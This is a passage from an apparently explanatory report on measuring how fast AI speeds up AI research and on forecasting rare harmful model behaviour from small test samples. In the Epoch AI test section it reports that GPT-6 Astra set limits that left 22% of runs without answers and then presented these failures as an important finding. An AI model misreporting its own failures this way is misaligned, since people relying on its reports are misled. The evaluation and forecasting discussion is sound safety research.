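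The threshold also requires AI to be a plausible cause. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

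METR published its estimate on November 5, five days before Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, so the public estimate may have come almost four months late.

Any measure of the speed of progress will be late to show a change. Suppose an index normally rises 14 points a year, as Epoch AI found for reasoning models, and that rate doubles. After three months, the newest model would be only 3.5 points above the old trend. Claude Fable 5's score had a 90% interval of about 3.2 points in each direction, so a single model would barely stand out. Analysts would need several more models to be sure the slope had changed.

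A large jump by one model can also be a false alarm. Mythos Preview's score jumped so much in April 2026 that Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examined whether the gain was as large as it looked. Anthropic might have tuned the model to its internal benchmarks, or the jump might have come from a bigger, more expensive type of model, in which case progress could soon slow down again. The general index and results on AISI's cyber ranges rose in the same month, so neither gave early warning of the other's rise.

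The average gave better warning when it included unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that recent internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Specialists had expected much less, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Both the average and the experts' forecasts therefore lagged behind actual progress, but the average was at least corrected as new models were added.

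### Why complete tasks gave no warning here

A test that required models to do whole jobs would not have shown the acceleration. Epoch AI ran such a test in October 2026, giving six models 11 tasks from its own work. The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in the October 23 issue of *The Epoch Brief*. Staff marked the results by the standards they apply to human employees.

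*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but that Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. In another task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch AI's style.

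The models may have met the easier requirements, but a result is usable only if it meets all of them. The 65% therefore does not mean that the models were 65% of the way to doing the job. Newer models also fell short when Hong repeated the test in November.

The share of work that staff could accept was the better measure for a threshold that describes replacing researchers, because the high general scores would have been a false alarm. General scores were the better measure for a threshold that describes faster progress. Anthropic announced that it had crossed its threshold in the same month that the best models failed Epoch AI's test. People can work much faster with a model that does part of a job, even if they have to correct the result.

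METR had pointed out this gap in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February argument that the risk from automated research was very low. The argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR agreed with the conclusion for the models of the time, but asked for evidence that would give earlier warning.

Work that staff can accept is a clear signal once a model produces it. Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. A record of which tasks have reached this point would show automation spreading through a job, but it would give little advance warning.

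### Forecasting rare behaviours from small samples

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have tried to predict harmful behaviour from tests in which a model has not yet shown any. A test might use a few thousand requests, while the public will send a released model billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used the largest probabilities of harmful behaviour in a small sample of requests to estimate the worst behaviour among many more.

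Testers first measured, for each request, the probability that the model responds in a specified harmful way. For a fixed piece of text, they can calculate this by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each successive token, without waiting for the text to appear. For broader behaviours, they sample many responses to the same request. This gives a probability such as one in a million where an ordinary test would record only a failure.

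Jones and colleagues then looked at the highest of these probabilities. They converted each probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests scoring above a given value falls in a straight line as that value rises. The researchers fitted that line to the few highest-scoring requests and extended it to much larger numbers of requests.

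Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 requests, the highest probability is 10⁻⁴ (one in 10,000) and the tenth highest is 10⁻⁶ (one in a million). Then one request in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line continues, the exponent shrinks by a further third of its current size each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

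| Number of requests | Probability for the worst request |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

A tester who sent each of the 1,000 requests once would have a better than 99.9% chance of seeing no harmful response. The average and the worst observed behaviour would then both look perfect. Yet the forecast is that a million users' requests would include one that gets a harmful response about once in every 15 tries.

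Jones and colleagues tested the method on behaviours such as giving dangerous chemical instructions and acting to gain power. It worked when forecasting for up to a thousand times as many requests as the forecast was based on. In the tests on dangerous information, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is accurate enough to tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-hundred risk, but not to decide a close case.

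The method depends on the sample resembling real use. An attacker searching for requests that work draws from a different distribution than ordinary users, and may find a worse request much sooner. The straight line could also bend beyond the range the researchers checked. The forecast covers one fixed model as its use grows, so it gives no advance warning about the next model.

Estimating a model's probability of success avoids a weakness of records. Two models that have never completed a dangerous task have the same record, zero. But if one has a success probability of one in 10,000 on its most promising attempts and the other has one in a billion, the first is much closer to danger, and a tester who can estimate these probabilities will know this before either model succeeds. The estimate takes one calculation per request when success means producing a fixed harmful text. No single text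 counts as success in a 32-step attack, so testers still have to run the model many times or measure how far it gets.
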